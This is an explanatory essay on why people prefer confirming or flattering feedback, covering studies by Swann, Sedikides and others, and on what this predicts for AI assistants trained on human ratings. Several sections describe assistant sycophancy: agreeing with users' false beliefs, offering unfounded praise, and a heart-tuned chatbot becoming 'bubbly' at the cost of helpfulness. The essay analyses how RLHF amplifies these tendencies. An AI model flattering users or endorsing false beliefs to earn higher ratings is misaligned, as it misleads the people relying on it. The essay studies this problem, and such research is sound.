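# Why people prefer feedback that confirms what they think, and what this predicts for AI assistants

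## Confirming feedback and how ratings train AI assistants

People tend to like feedback that agrees with what they already believe about themselves or the world. Psychologists have studied this preference and several similar ones for decades. It also matters for AI, because companies train AI assistants (chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) partly on people's ratings of answers. If raters score an answer higher because it agrees with them, training will make the assistant agree more often, including with people who are wrong.

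Confirming feedback agrees with what the recipient already believes. If a woman who thinks she writes badly shows a friend an essay and the friend tells her it is excellent, the feedback is pleasant but not confirming, because it contradicts her belief. Whether it is accurate depends on the essay, not on her opinion or her friend's.

People with negative beliefs about their own traits, abilities or worth (negative self-views) do seem to notice the difference between liking feedback and thinking it is correct. *The Saboteur Within* (Ashokkumar and Swann, 2020) quotes one such participant from a 1992 experiment, who thought aloud while choosing between an evaluator who had been favourable and one who had been critical. The participant liked the favourable evaluation but then wondered whether it was correct.

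Self-enhancement is the motive to see oneself favourably, and self-verification is the motive to have one's existing self-view confirmed. The two are hard to tell apart in most people, because most people think fairly well of themselves. Kwang and Swann (2010), in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, note that people routinely claim to be better off than average. Someone who thinks she writes well and hears that her essay is excellent gets both pleasure and confirmation. Experimenters can therefore tell which motive is at work only by studying people with negative self-views. When Kwang and Swann pooled the research, they had to drop studies that discussed self-verification but never measured how the participants saw themselves.

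Confirming and accurate feedback are also easy to confuse because they feel the same to the person receiving them. *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?* (Swann, Pelham and Krull, 1989) calls feedback "subjectively accurate" when it fits a person's view of herself. The woman would think "Your sentences are clumsy" was accurate, but if the essay is good, the remark is confirming and false. Beliefs about the world work the same way, and confirming them can also be unpleasant. If a man is convinced that the mole on his arm is cancer, a chatbot that agrees with him confirms his belief and upsets him, but may still be wrong.

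People are right about many everyday things, so an answer that agrees with them is often correct. A high rating for such an answer does not show whether the rater liked it for being correct or for agreeing with them.

### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or praise the user where the facts or the user's interests call for something else. Suppose a user thinks her essay is terrible. If the essay is excellent, an assistant that calls it excellent is right. If the essay is poor, the same praise is sycophantic, even though it contradicts what she believes. If the essay is good but she says it is terrible, an assistant that agrees is also being sycophantic, even though she gets no pleasure from it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found something close to this last case in assistants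 from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants criticised a passage of text more when the user professed to dislike it than when the user gave no opinion.

In ordinary English, a sycophant has a motive. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects dictionary entries alongside a 2021 description by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra of people who will do whatever makes you happy in the short term. Researchers call an assistant sycophantic for its behaviour alone, but they define that behaviour differently. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, count only agreement with a false belief that the user has signalled, and leave out mistakes the model would have made anyway. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) screens out such mistakes by including a question in its experiments only if the model answers correctly when nobody has suggested a wrong answer. It also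 treats flattery of the user as a separate behaviour from agreement with a false claim. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) uses a broader definition that does not require a factual error, so unfounded praise can qualify, but it does not treat warmth, politeness or genuine agreement as faults in themselves.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as "inappropriate agreement". Applying any definition like this requires deciding whether the user was right. Counting how often an assistant agrees would be far easier, but it would treat every correct "yes" as a fault. The paper uses an automated grader, which sorts users' claims into categories such as valid, refuted, contested and impossible to verify, and then judges whether the reply should have pushed back. The grader matched the majority of three human judges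 on 275 of 299 test examples.

### How ratings become behaviour

The usual training procedure, outlined by Sharma and colleagues, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Many thousands of these choices make up the preference data. The company then uses this data to train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, which scores answers to a prompt. The scores predict which answers people would choose, including answers that nobody has read.

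Once the preference model is trained, the process no longer needs human raters. The assistant writes answers to new prompts, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the raters tended to favor agreement and the preference model learned that tendency, the assistant gets higher scores for agreeing.

A common way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

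P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(rA-rB)))

P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B, rA and rB are the scores of the two answers, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's score is one point higher than B's, and to 88% if it is two points higher. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the probability, because a score has meaning only relative to another score.

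Training uses the formula in reverse, to find the scores that make people's actual choices most probable. Suppose 55% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user's false belief to one that corrects it. The agreeing answer's score would then be higher by the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2.

A slight preference among raters for agreement can become a strong habit in the assistant if the company pushes hard for high scores. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised version of training that multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the optimisation pressure, then rescales the results to add up to one. As an illustration, suppose the untrained assistant agrees with the false belief half the time, and each agreeing answer scores 0.2 more than each correcting one. Agreement then rises from 50% to 73% with β at 5, and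 to 88% with β at 10.

The result also depends on how often the assistant agreed with the false belief before training. A rate of 1% would rise to just under 3% with β at 5. If raters lean towards correction, the same calculation gives a fall in agreement. The lean towards agreement in real data is modest. In three public datasets, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found margins of 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points in favour of the more agreeable answer.

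Meta has tested a version of this on live users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply, which only about one message in a thousand receives. They trained a model to predict hearts and added its score, at different weights, to existing scores for helpfulness and safety. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, and its tone became more positive and "bubbly", but its helpfulness score dropped. With too much weight on hearts, the model began ending its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so a warm goodbye is presumably an easy way to earn one.

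This is good evidence that ratings can shape how pleasant an assistant's manner is. Han and colleagues tracked hearts, helpfulness, safety and tone, but not whether the assistant agreed with people who were mistaken. A more cheerful assistant may or may not do that more often.

### Who does the rating

The Meta AI users were recipient raters, meaning that each rated an answer to their own question. Chatbot Arena voters are also recipient raters, since they put their own question to two models on a public website and pick the better reply. Outside raters judge answers to other people's questions. Han and colleagues describe the traditional source of ratings as expert annotators who follow written guidelines, and these annotators are a fairly clear example of outside raters.

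Some raters fall between the two because they are asked to imagine being the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that the crowdworkers for HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), people rated their own conversations, and outsiders then rated the same conversations as if they had been the user. One person can also take both roles. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset called Community Alignment, for which 3,603 annotators in five countries compared answers first to set prompts and then to their own questions. They were told to go by personal opinion throughout.

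Psychology gives some reason to expect a woman who receives feedback on her own essay to rate it differently from a stranger who overhears it, because only her self-view is at stake. *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) pooled earlier experiments on ingratiation, which is praise, agreement or favours meant to win someone's liking. Ingratiation raised people's liking for the ingratiator more than their ratings of the ingratiator's performance, and its effect depended on whether they were its target or were only watching.

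In *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, Peck and Levashina (2017) found that job candidates' efforts to impress an interviewer correlated more strongly with that interviewer's ratings (0.27) than with an observer's (0.11), on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with observers' ratings was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

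Many experiments in this field use an effect size called d instead, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals within a group vary. If journey times on two bus routes have a standard deviation of ten minutes, and one route takes five minutes longer on average, d is 0.5. For two groups of equal size, correlations of 0.27 and 0.11 correspond to a d of about 0.56 and 0.22.

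The gap between interviewers and observers is uncertain, because the observers' figure comes from only 943 people and its margin of error overlaps with the interviewers'. Peck and Levashina also explain the gap by mental load: an interviewer has to ask questions, listen and score all at once, which leaves little attention for discounting charm. Someone reading a chatbot's reply is under no such strain. The gap may therefore not carry over to chatbots if load is the whole explanation, but it should if people simply like hearing good things about themselves.

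Flattery can also work on bystanders. Cavazza and Guidetti, in *Captatio Benevolentiae*, had Italian students read a speech by a fictitious candidate who praised either the students' own group or another one. In the first experiment, with 63 students, the onlookers' opinion of the candidate fell between that of the flattered students and that of students who read no flattery, and did not differ significantly from either. Across both experiments, Cavazza and Guidetti conclude that flattery helped the candidate with onlookers too, probably because praising others looks kind. Earlier work had suggested that onlookers would doubt a flatterer's sincerity, since the praise did nothing for their own self-esteem. People who rate an AI assistant's answers to strangers might also reward kindness. Chan and Sengupta, in *Observing flattery*, add that onlookers may approve of a sincere-sounding compliment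 on reflection but still react less warmly in the moment, because they compare themselves with the person who received it.

The case that users and outside raters would rate replies differently is more direct for beliefs about the world. Someone who asks a chatbot why experts lie about climate change probably believes that they lie, and an outside rater may well not. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts therefore produces more sycophantic assistants than training on independent ratings. They also point out that using independent raters would not remove the problem, since a rater can share the user's misconception, or can reject it and still prefer the more supportive reply.

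Recipients know their own situation better than outsiders do. For example, only the person with the broken boiler can tell whether the advice fixed it. A higher rating from a recipient could therefore reflect either better information or a preference for agreement, and the rating alone is not enough to tell which. Crowdworkers who pretend to have asked the question do not have the user's problem and usually do not hold the user's belief, so their ratings should be more like an outsider's than a user's.

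## Which questions people ask about themselves

Besides praise or confirmation, people might want the truth about themselves, a motive psychologists call self-assessment. Sedikides (1993), in *Assessment, enhancement, and verification determinants of the self-evaluation process*, compared this motive with the desire for praise (self-enhancement) and the desire for confirmation (self-verification) by looking at which questions people chose to ask themselves.

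Participants chose questions to ask themselves to find out whether they had particular personality traits. The traits were positive or negative, and either central or peripheral to how people see themselves. For many people, kindness would be a central positive trait and punctuality a peripheral one. The questions differed in diagnosticity and in confirmation value.

Diagnosticity is how well a question separates people who have a trait from people who have its opposite. Suppose 80% of kind people and 20% of unkind people would answer yes to "Would I give up a Saturday to help a neighbour move house?" A woman who thinks she is equally likely to be kind or unkind should be 80% sure that she is kind after a yes, and 20% sure after a no. If 55% of kind people and 50% of unkind people would answer yes to "Do I like dogs?", she should be only 52% sure after a yes to that question, and 47% sure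 after a no.

A question's confirmation value is how strongly an answer to it can confirm that the person has the trait. Some questions can give strong evidence for a trait but only weak evidence against it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a woman is kind, and that 5% of kind people and 0.5% of unkind people have given a kidney to a stranger. If she were asked whether she had done this, a yes would raise the probability that she is kind to 91%, but a no would lower it only to 49%.

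Each motive predicts different questions. Someone who only wants the truth should ask highly diagnostic questions about both good and bad traits. She might ask the most diagnostic ones about peripheral traits, because she is probably less certain about those.

Sedikides describes self-verification as the pursuit of highly certain self-knowledge. On this view, people should ask themselves about their central traits, good or bad, because they are usually surest about those. A woman who is certain she isn't cruel can confirm this by asking herself a searching question about cruelty and answering no.

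Self-enhancement predicts searching questions about good traits and feeble ones about bad traits, especially when the traits are central and the answer matters more.

Participants chose more diagnostic questions about central positive traits than about central negative ones, and they tended to confirm that they had the positive traits and not the negative ones. Sedikides concluded that self-enhancement influenced the process most, followed by self-verification. Gregg, Hepper and Sedikides (2011) later gave the same order in *Quantifying self-motives*, with self-assessment last, but added that the pattern did not always hold.

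People who want to flatter themselves pick harder questions about their good traits because a yes to a searching question about kindness gives them much better reason to think they are kind than a yes to an easy one. They also take little risk by asking when they already expect to say yes. Self-enhancement can therefore look rigorous, but it is biased because people are rigorous only about their good traits.

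Most people think they are kind, so a searching question about kindness would serve both self-verification and self-enhancement. Questions about negative traits better distinguish the two motives. If participants had mainly wanted to confirm firm self-views, they should have questioned themselves as searchingly about cruelty as about kindness, and they didn't. The result is an average, though, and few people have a firmly negative view of their own central traits.

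In *Self-Enhancement and Self-Protection Motivation*, Sedikides, Skowronski and Gaertner (2004) went further, arguing that self-enhancement is generally stronger than either of the other motives. William Swann, who developed the theory of self-verification, and his colleagues have challenged this kind of claim, mainly by testing people with negative self-views.

### Tests that could bring bad news

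The psychologist Yaacov Trope made the best-known case for self-assessment. In his 1979 and 1980 studies, as Gregg, Hepper and Sedikides describe them, people chose difficult tasks that could give them accurate information about themselves over easy tasks that could give them only welcome information.

Passing an easy test is pleasant, but people learn little from it. If 98% of able people and 90% of less able people pass, someone who starts out 50% sure that she is able should be only 52% sure after passing. If 60% of able people and 10% of less able people pass a harder test, she should be 86% sure after passing it but only 31% sure after failing. Someone who only wanted to feel good about herself and was unsure of passing would have a reason to avoid the harder test.

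For someone who is confident of passing, a harder test is also more flattering, because passing it is stronger evidence of ability. So a preference for diagnostic tests is good evidence for self-assessment only when people have real doubts about how they will do.

Sedikides and Gregg offer another explanation in *Self-Enhancement*. They distinguish candid self-enhancement, in which people take the first chance to look good, from tactical self-enhancement, in which people accept accurate information now so that they can improve and have better grounds for pride later. A pianist who asks a strict teacher to list her mistakes might want to know how well she plays, or she might want to win a competition next year and feel proud of it.

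It is hard to tell from behaviour which of these motives a person has. A test that can expose a weakness but not reveal a strength would appeal both to someone who wants the truth and to someone who plans to fix the weakness. This may not matter much for predicting how people rate an AI assistant, since both people have a reason to value accurate criticism. Gregg, Sedikides and Gebauer write in *Dynamics of Identity* that there are many probable signs of both self-enhancement and self-assessment, so it seems more useful to ask when each motive is stronger.

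### What shifts the balance

The questions people ask about themselves depend partly on whether they still have a decision to make. Gregg, Hepper and Sedikides cite research in which people preferred accurate feedback before making a decision and positive feedback afterwards. For example, a man deciding whether to leave his job and open a bakery can act on the news that his bread is mediocre, but after he has signed the lease, hearing it would mostly be painful.

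People tend to want accurate feedback about traits they think they can change, and positive feedback about traits they think are fixed. A writer might therefore welcome criticism of a draft more than criticism of their talent, even if both are about the same clumsy paragraph.

Plausibility also limits self-enhancement. Even people who like themselves dislike excessive praise, according to work that Gregg and colleagues review. Low mood and social norms weaken self-enhancement too. Accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's judgment to someone, may also weaken it.

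The effect of thinking harder depends on what people think about. Sedikides, Horton and Gregg (2007) call it "descriptive introspection" when people ask themselves whether they have a trait, which is close to what participants did in the 1993 experiments. Explaining why they might or might not have the trait, by contrast, seems to curb self-enhancement.

*When Does Introspection Bear Fruit?* (Hixon and Swann, 1993) reports that participants who had an opportunity to reflect on themselves were particularly likely to rate feedback that confirmed their self-views as a good description of them. In another of the experiments, reflection brought people's self-ratings closer to their friends' ratings of them. These results give some reason to expect a considered rating of an assistant's answer to differ from a quick thumbs-up, but the considered rating could still be biased, because a self-view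 that survives reflection can be wrong.

When the stakes are high, people seem to prefer flattery if the subject matters to their self-view, but accuracy if they have a practical use for the information. Sedikides and Gregg report that self-enhancement occurs mainly in areas that matter to the person. They quote the psychologist William James, who was mortified if others knew more psychology than he did but content to know no Greek. If James had needed to pass a Greek exam the following week, he would presumably have wanted accurate feedback on his Greek.

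### Asking people what feedback they want

A more direct method is to ask people which feedback they would like, and the answers vary by group. In a study that Gregg and colleagues summarise, male adolescents in custody generally ranked accurate feedback highest, then positive and constructive feedback, and confirming feedback lowest. In another study, American and Chinese undergraduates preferred positive feedback to all the other kinds. The first sample was small, and the adolescents and undergraduates differed in so many ways that the difference in their answers is hard to explain. Still, the contrast makes it less plausible that a single ranking of the motives applies to everyone.

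Gregg and colleagues were more interested in how individuals differ. They wrote an eight-item questionnaire covering self-enhancement, self-verification, self-assessment and self-improvement (the desire to become better). They gave it to five samples of 40 to 251 people, mostly students at the University of Southampton.

In one sample, 96 students completed the questionnaire and later spent half an hour in pairs building a bridge from newspaper and sticky tape. The researchers promised them individual feedback on their performance. Each student then read summaries of four kinds of feedback, each designed to satisfy a different motive, and rated how much they wanted each kind. The researchers never gave the promised feedback. An advantage of this design is that students were choosing feedback they expected to receive about something they had just done.

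Another sample consisted of 102 mathematics students who took part over three days. On the last day, they read four descriptions of themselves, ranging from favourable to unfavourable. They rated how much they would like each description to be true and how accurate they thought it was, which separates wanting to hear something from believing it.

Across the samples, people with a strong desire to see themselves favourably (self-enhancement) also tended to want their self-views confirmed (self-verification). People who wanted the truth about themselves also tended to want to improve. Those who scored higher on self-enhancement and self-verification preferred positive feedback more strongly and thought it was more accurate.

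Gregg and colleagues had expected self-enhancement and self-verification to go together, since the same compliment satisfies both in most people. The link with perceived accuracy is harder to interpret, because the same people also tended to have traits associated with positive self-views, such as high self-esteem. They may have believed the favourable descriptions because they wanted to, or because the descriptions fitted what they already thought. Some may have been right to believe them. A questionnaire also depends on people knowing their own motives and admitting them, and it is hard to admit to wanting flattery.

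### Private questions and other people's feedback

Choosing questions to ask oneself is quite different from reading someone else's opinion. In the 1993 experiments, participants supplied their own answers. A woman who asks herself whether she would help a neighbour can remember the time she did and forget the three times she didn't, but she can't select what the neighbour says in a letter. Feedback from someone else can also surprise the recipient, who has to decide whether the source is competent and sincere.

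Sedikides and Gregg cite evidence that an audience sometimes increases self-enhancement and sometimes reduces it. They note that people generally dislike open self-praise in others, which gives anyone with an audience a reason to be modest. Self-enhancement clearly occurs in private too, although even then people may be comparing themselves with others they imagine.

Someone alone with a chatbot has no audience to be modest for, but she didn't write the feedback and can't be sure what it will be. The 1993 result is therefore at best suggestive about chatbots. A closer test would give people feedback about themselves that they believed came from an AI system.

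### Fictitious predictions from an AI

Pataranutaporn, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind at the MIT Media Lab and presented it in *Personal Validation Effect in LLMs* at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Lee's master's thesis, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), gives a fuller account.

The researchers recruited 300 adults online and kept 238 after removing incomplete responses and people who failed attention checks. Participants gave their date, hour and place of birth, took a short personality test, and played an investment game in which they divided $10,000 of virtual money among high-, medium- and low-risk investments over ten rounds. They expected personalised predictions about their future investing, based on their answers and how they had played.

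In fact the researchers had written the predictions in advance, using ChatGPT to generate variations. They randomly assigned participants to receive favourable or unfavourable predictions, with 119 people in each group. The favourable predictions described a rational investor who had a good grasp of their emotions and would earn above-average returns. The unfavourable ones described an impulsive investor who would do worse than average.

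Everyone read three predictions in random order, one supposedly from an AI model, one from astrology and one from personality psychology. They then rated each prediction's validity, personalisation, reliability and usefulness by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages below combine all three supposed sources, and the d values are calculated from Lee's averages and standard deviations.

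| Rating | Favourable predictions | Unfavourable predictions | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 4.89 | 3.70 | 0.76 |
| Personalisation | 5.18 | 3.70 | 0.90 |
| Reliability | 4.07 | 3.32 | 0.43 |
| Usefulness | 4.34 | 3.61 | 0.42 |

Participants rated favourable predictions higher on every scale. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report increases of 36% for validity, 42% for personalisation, 27% for reliability and 22% for usefulness, from a statistical model that adjusts for age, education, personality and other characteristics. These percentages depend on how the scale is numbered. If it had run from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the same answers would have given 48% for validity instead of 36%. The gap in points is easier to interpret. For the validity of the AI predictions, the model's estimate is 1.37 points out of a possible 6.

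The AI label made little difference to the gap between ratings of favourable and unfavourable predictions, which was about the same for all three sources. People did rate astrology 0.66 points less valid than AI. They seem to bring their preference for favourable predictions to AI, as they would to a horoscope.

Careful thinkers were not clearly less influenced by favourable wording. Lee measured careful thinking by combining a test of resisting wrong first answers with a questionnaire about enjoying mental effort. Higher scores did not significantly change the effect of favourable wording on perceived validity. They slightly reduced its effect on reliability, but this result was exploratory and only just reached statistical significance.

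The name "personal validation effect" can be misleading here because it originally referred to people accepting vague, general statements as uniquely true of themselves. The psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated this in 1949 by giving participants generic personality descriptions that they believed he had tailored to them. Pataranutaporn and colleagues instead tested whether favourable statements are more convincing than unfavourable ones. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, a 2024 paper on the same experiment, describes the fictitious predictions as convincing in general. That fits the favourable group better than the unfavourable group, which on average rated validity below the scale's midpoint of 4.

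The study had no neutral prediction for comparison, so the gap could come from people believing good news too readily, resisting bad news, or both. The researchers also did not ask participants beforehand how well they thought they invested, so their results can't separate self-enhancement from self-verification. Lee suggests that positive predictions probably matched both what people hoped and how they saw themselves.

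Random assignment rules out the explanation that people who received favourable predictions were better investors on average. But if most people in both groups were careful with money, the statement about being rational would have been true more often than the statement about being impulsive, and some of the gap would reflect good judgment. This explanation works less well for the forecast of above-average returns, which can't be right for most people unless a few do very badly.

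### What this predicts about ratings

Users can be expected to rate an AI assistant's favourable feedback about them as more accurate, not just nicer. In the MIT study, favourable wording raised perceived validity more than perceived usefulness. A company therefore couldn't remove the bias just by telling users to ignore tone and rate for accuracy, because a user who believes a compliment will honestly rate it as accurate.

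The study offers only partial support. Participants did not rate how much they liked the predictions, so someone annoyed by an unfavourable one might have rated it lower on every scale. They also read short, fixed texts and never had a conversation. Nobody rated predictions addressed to other people, so the study can't show whether the gap is larger for recipients than for outside raters.

Researchers could test this directly by having an assistant give writers feedback on essays of known quality, making it too kind for some and too harsh for others by the same amount. The writers and a group of strangers would then rate the feedback's accuracy. If the prediction is right, kind feedback should be rated more accurate than harsh feedback by a wider margin among the writers than among the strangers. A similar margin in both groups would suggest that people find kind feedback more credible whoever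 it is about.

The advantage should also shrink when the writer can still revise the essay or when the praise is too extravagant to believe. If self-verification contributes, the advantage should be smaller among writers who already thought badly of their essays.

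## Why people who think badly of themselves choose critical feedback

William Swann's self-verification theory predicts that a man who is sure he is dull would rather spend time with someone who finds him dull than with someone who finds him fascinating. Swann and his colleagues give two reasons for expecting this.

One reason people who think badly of themselves choose critical feedback is that a stable self-view makes life more predictable. A man who believes he is bad with numbers knows which jobs to avoid and when to ask for help. If someone calls him a gifted accountant, either that person is wrong or he has misjudged himself, and the second possibility is unsettling. Ashokkumar and Swann illustrate this with one of the neurologist Oliver Sacks's patients. The patient had lost so much of his memory that he forgot who he was and no longer knew how to act towards people.

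The other reason is that people get along better when they have realistic expectations of each other. If the man's boss also thinks he is a gifted accountant, she may put him in charge of the accounts, and both of them will regret it. Swann and colleagues argue that people therefore try to correct impressions that are too favourable as well as those that are too harsh.

Kwang and Swann estimate that about 70% of people in an ordinary sample have positive self-views, so the key test is what the others choose. Self-enhancement theory predicts that people with negative self-views will choose praise like everyone else, while self-verification theory predicts that they will choose criticism, or at least want praise less.

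### Choosing a critic

In *Why People Self-Verify*, Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler (1992) asked people with positive and negative self-views whether they would rather meet an evaluator who had judged them favourably or one who had judged them unfavourably. Participants thought aloud into a tape recorder as they decided. Those with positive self-views tended to choose the favourable evaluator, and those with negative self-views the unfavourable one.

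The recordings give some idea of why. Ashokkumar and Swann quote a participant who said the critic "better reflects my own view of myself, from experience". People don't always know or admit why they choose something, but someone trying to look good would be unlikely to invent this reason.

Swann (1997) counts more than a dozen replications in different laboratories. The effect may be modest, though. When Kwang and Swann later pooled the research, they listed correlations of 0.13 for self-verification and 0.14 for self-enhancement in one of the 1992 experiments, which had 81 participants.

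Some critics objected that Swann's participants had only mildly negative self-views. People with severe depression are in more distress, so they might want praise more. *Self-Verification in Clinical Depression* (Giesler, Josephs and Swann, 1996) therefore compared 28 people with major depression, identified by a structured clinical interview, with 25 people who had low self-esteem but were not depressed and 20 who had high self-esteem.

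Participants filled in questionnaires and then heard that two graduate students were each writing a personality profile of them. They would have time to read only one, so they had to choose based on short summaries, which were the same for everyone. One described a happy, confident and well-adjusted person, and the other described someone unhappy who lacked confidence and was uncomfortable around others. After choosing, participants rated the accuracy of each summary from 1 to 11.

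| Group | Chose the unfavourable profile | Accuracy of favourable summary | Accuracy of unfavourable summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| High self-esteem | 25% | 9.70 | 2.45 |
| Low self-esteem | 64% | 6.60 | 6.48 |
| Depressed | 82% | 5.67 | 7.89 |

People mostly chose the profile they thought was more accurate. In the low self-esteem group, all 11 people who found the unfavourable profile more accurate chose it, and 8 of the 11 who found the favourable profile more accurate chose that one. The difference in choices between the depressed and low self-esteem groups could be due to chance.

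The depressed participants were still interested in praise. On average, they rated their desire to read the favourable profile at 7.93 out of 11, compared with 9.86 for the unfavourable one. Giesler and colleagues also had everyone rank five attributes, such as intelligence and social competence, by how much they wanted feedback on each. Of the depressed participants, 36% put their best attribute first, compared with 48% of those with low self-esteem and 58% of those with high self-esteem.

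The unfavourable summary in this experiment was probably true of the depressed participants, since people with major depression are usually unhappy. A participant who only wanted the truth would therefore have made the same choice as one who wanted confirmation. A better test would use people whose negative self-views are wrong, such as good writers who think they write badly.

### Strengths and weaknesses

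Few people think badly of everything about themselves. When Swann and colleagues surveyed 486 students for their 1989 paper, 80% of those with very low self-esteem named at least one good attribute, and 65% of those with very high self-esteem named at least one bad one. The researchers could therefore test the desire for favorable feedback and the desire for confirming feedback in the same person.

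In the first experiment, 43 female students thought they were trying out a computer program that analysed personalities. Each ranked five attributes by how much she wanted the computer's feedback on them. For each attribute, she also chose two of six questions for the computer to answer. Three invited praise, such as one about her greatest asset at sports, and three invited criticism, such as one about her largest problem.

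The main analysis covered 20 students who clearly thought they had one good attribute and one bad one. Half of them most wanted to hear about their best attribute, and only 5% most wanted to hear about their worst. But when they had to pick questions about their worst attribute, they chose an average of 1.25 critical questions and 0.75 favourable ones. For their best attribute, they chose an average of 0.70 critical and 1.30 favourable.

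A student who thinks she is good at music and bad at sports would rather get feedback on her music, but if the feedback is about sports, she wants to hear what she does badly. Her choice seems to depend less on her overall self-esteem than on what she thinks of the particular trait.

The evidence that people prefer criticism of their weaknesses is thin. The preference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it disappeared when Swann and colleagues included all the students, 29% of whom rated even their worst attribute as good. They also report that people with only slightly negative self-views generally don't prefer criticism.

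In another of the experiments, 26 students briefly met three strangers and then received fake ratings from them. Twenty-two preferred to get to know a stranger who had praised their best attribute over one who had criticised their worst. When both strangers had rated their worst attribute, 16 preferred the one who had rated it low and 10 the one who had rated it high. This split was close to even, and the difference again fell just short of significance.

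### Haste and distraction

Swann and his colleagues think that people react to praise in two steps. People first notice that it is positive, which is quick and pleasant. They then compare it with what they think of themselves, which takes more effort. Swann and his colleagues therefore expect even people who think badly of themselves to choose praise if something interrupts the second step.

Ashokkumar and Swann describe a 1990 study by Swann, Hixon, Stein-Seroussi and Gilbert in which participants chose between a favourable evaluator and a critical one. Participants who had to choose in a hurry picked the favourable evaluator, whatever they thought of themselves. Those with negative self-views picked the critic only when they had time to think. They also picked the favourable evaluator when they were distracted by having to rehearse a phone number while choosing.

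Hixon and Swann explain that people have to recall how they see themselves before they can look for someone who agrees. Someone busy remembering a phone number can still tell a compliment from an insult, but may not consider whether the compliment is true.

Mental effort before the choice may matter less than effort during it. Giesler and colleagues gave some participants a letter-shadowing task a few minutes before they saw the two summaries, and the task did not affect their choices.

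People with negative self-views may also react physically to praise. Ashokkumar and Swann describe a 2013 experiment in which these people's blood pressure, faces and posture suggested that they felt threatened by positive feedback, but energised and ready to engage after negative feedback. People with positive self-views showed the opposite pattern. This could still fit the two-step account if the signs of threat appeared only after people noticed that the praise didn't match their self-view.

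### Feelings, judgments, choices and relationships

In *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire* (1987), Swann, Griffin and colleagues proposed that people feel better about feedback when it is favorable (self-enhancement), but judge it by whether it matches how they already see themselves (self-verification). A man who thinks he is dull would enjoy hearing that he is fascinating, but he wouldn't believe it.

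Kwang and Swann tested this idea in a 2010 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. They counted a general preference for positive feedback as self-enhancement. They counted a difference between groups as self-verification if people with positive self-views preferred positive feedback more strongly than people with negative self-views did. If 90% of the first group and 60% of the second chose praise, that would count as evidence of both motives, even though most people in each group chose praise. So a self-verification effect doesn't necessarily mean that anyone prefers criticism.

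The results below are correlations.

| Reaction to feedback | Studies | Self-enhancement | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings | 25 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Judgments and other thinking | 38 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Seeking feedback | 19 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Relationships with a high risk of rejection | 10 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Relationships with a low risk of rejection | 5 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The second row covers several kinds of thinking, including what people remember and whether they credit themselves for a success. For judgments of accuracy alone, the two motives were about equal (0.31 for self-enhancement and 0.33 for self-verification). Kwang and Swann also report a significance test for accuracy that favours self-enhancement, but its sample size matches the larger set of studies they had before they removed unsuitable ones.

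In research on seeking feedback, self-verification was stronger when people had to choose which feedback to see (0.32, against 0.18 for self-enhancement), but self-enhancement was stronger when they rated how much they wanted each kind (0.41 against 0.27). A person can give praise a high rating and still choose criticism when they can have only one.

The relationship studies measured outcomes such as intimacy, satisfaction and divorce. People who were dating were happier with partners who thought highly of them, perhaps because a critical partner may be about to leave. Married people tended to do better with a spouse who saw them as they saw themselves, at least on specific traits like intelligence. Sorting the studies was partly a matter of judgment. Kwang and Swann put ratings of a spouse's overall worth in the high-risk group, and two divorce studies contributed results to both groups.

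Kwang and Swann report that all five differences in the table are highly significant, but they appear to have calculated the margins of error from the number of participants instead of the number of studies. Because results vary a lot between studies, this makes the averages look too certain. When the margins are based on the number of studies, the differences for feelings and for both kinds of relationship are still significant. Self-verification's lead is about 0.07 in judgments, with a margin of error of about 0.09, and 0.03 in seeking feedback, with a margin of 0.12, so neither motive is clearly stronger in those two areas.

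### Whether self-enhancement dominates

Sedikides and Gregg argued in 2008 that self-enhancement is the stronger motive and is central to mental life. They could explain the choice of a critic as tactical self-enhancement, in which people accept criticism now so that they can feel proud later. Swann and colleagues had already pointed out that people are keenest to confirm the self-views they are most certain of, which casts doubt on this kind of explanation. Someone who wanted to learn or improve would presumably ask about traits they were less sure of.

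Supporters of self-enhancement can also argue that the results for feelings show what people really want. Kwang and Swann reply that feelings are no better a guide to this than choices, and that people may enjoy praise because it usually comes with other good things, such as friendship or a pay rise.

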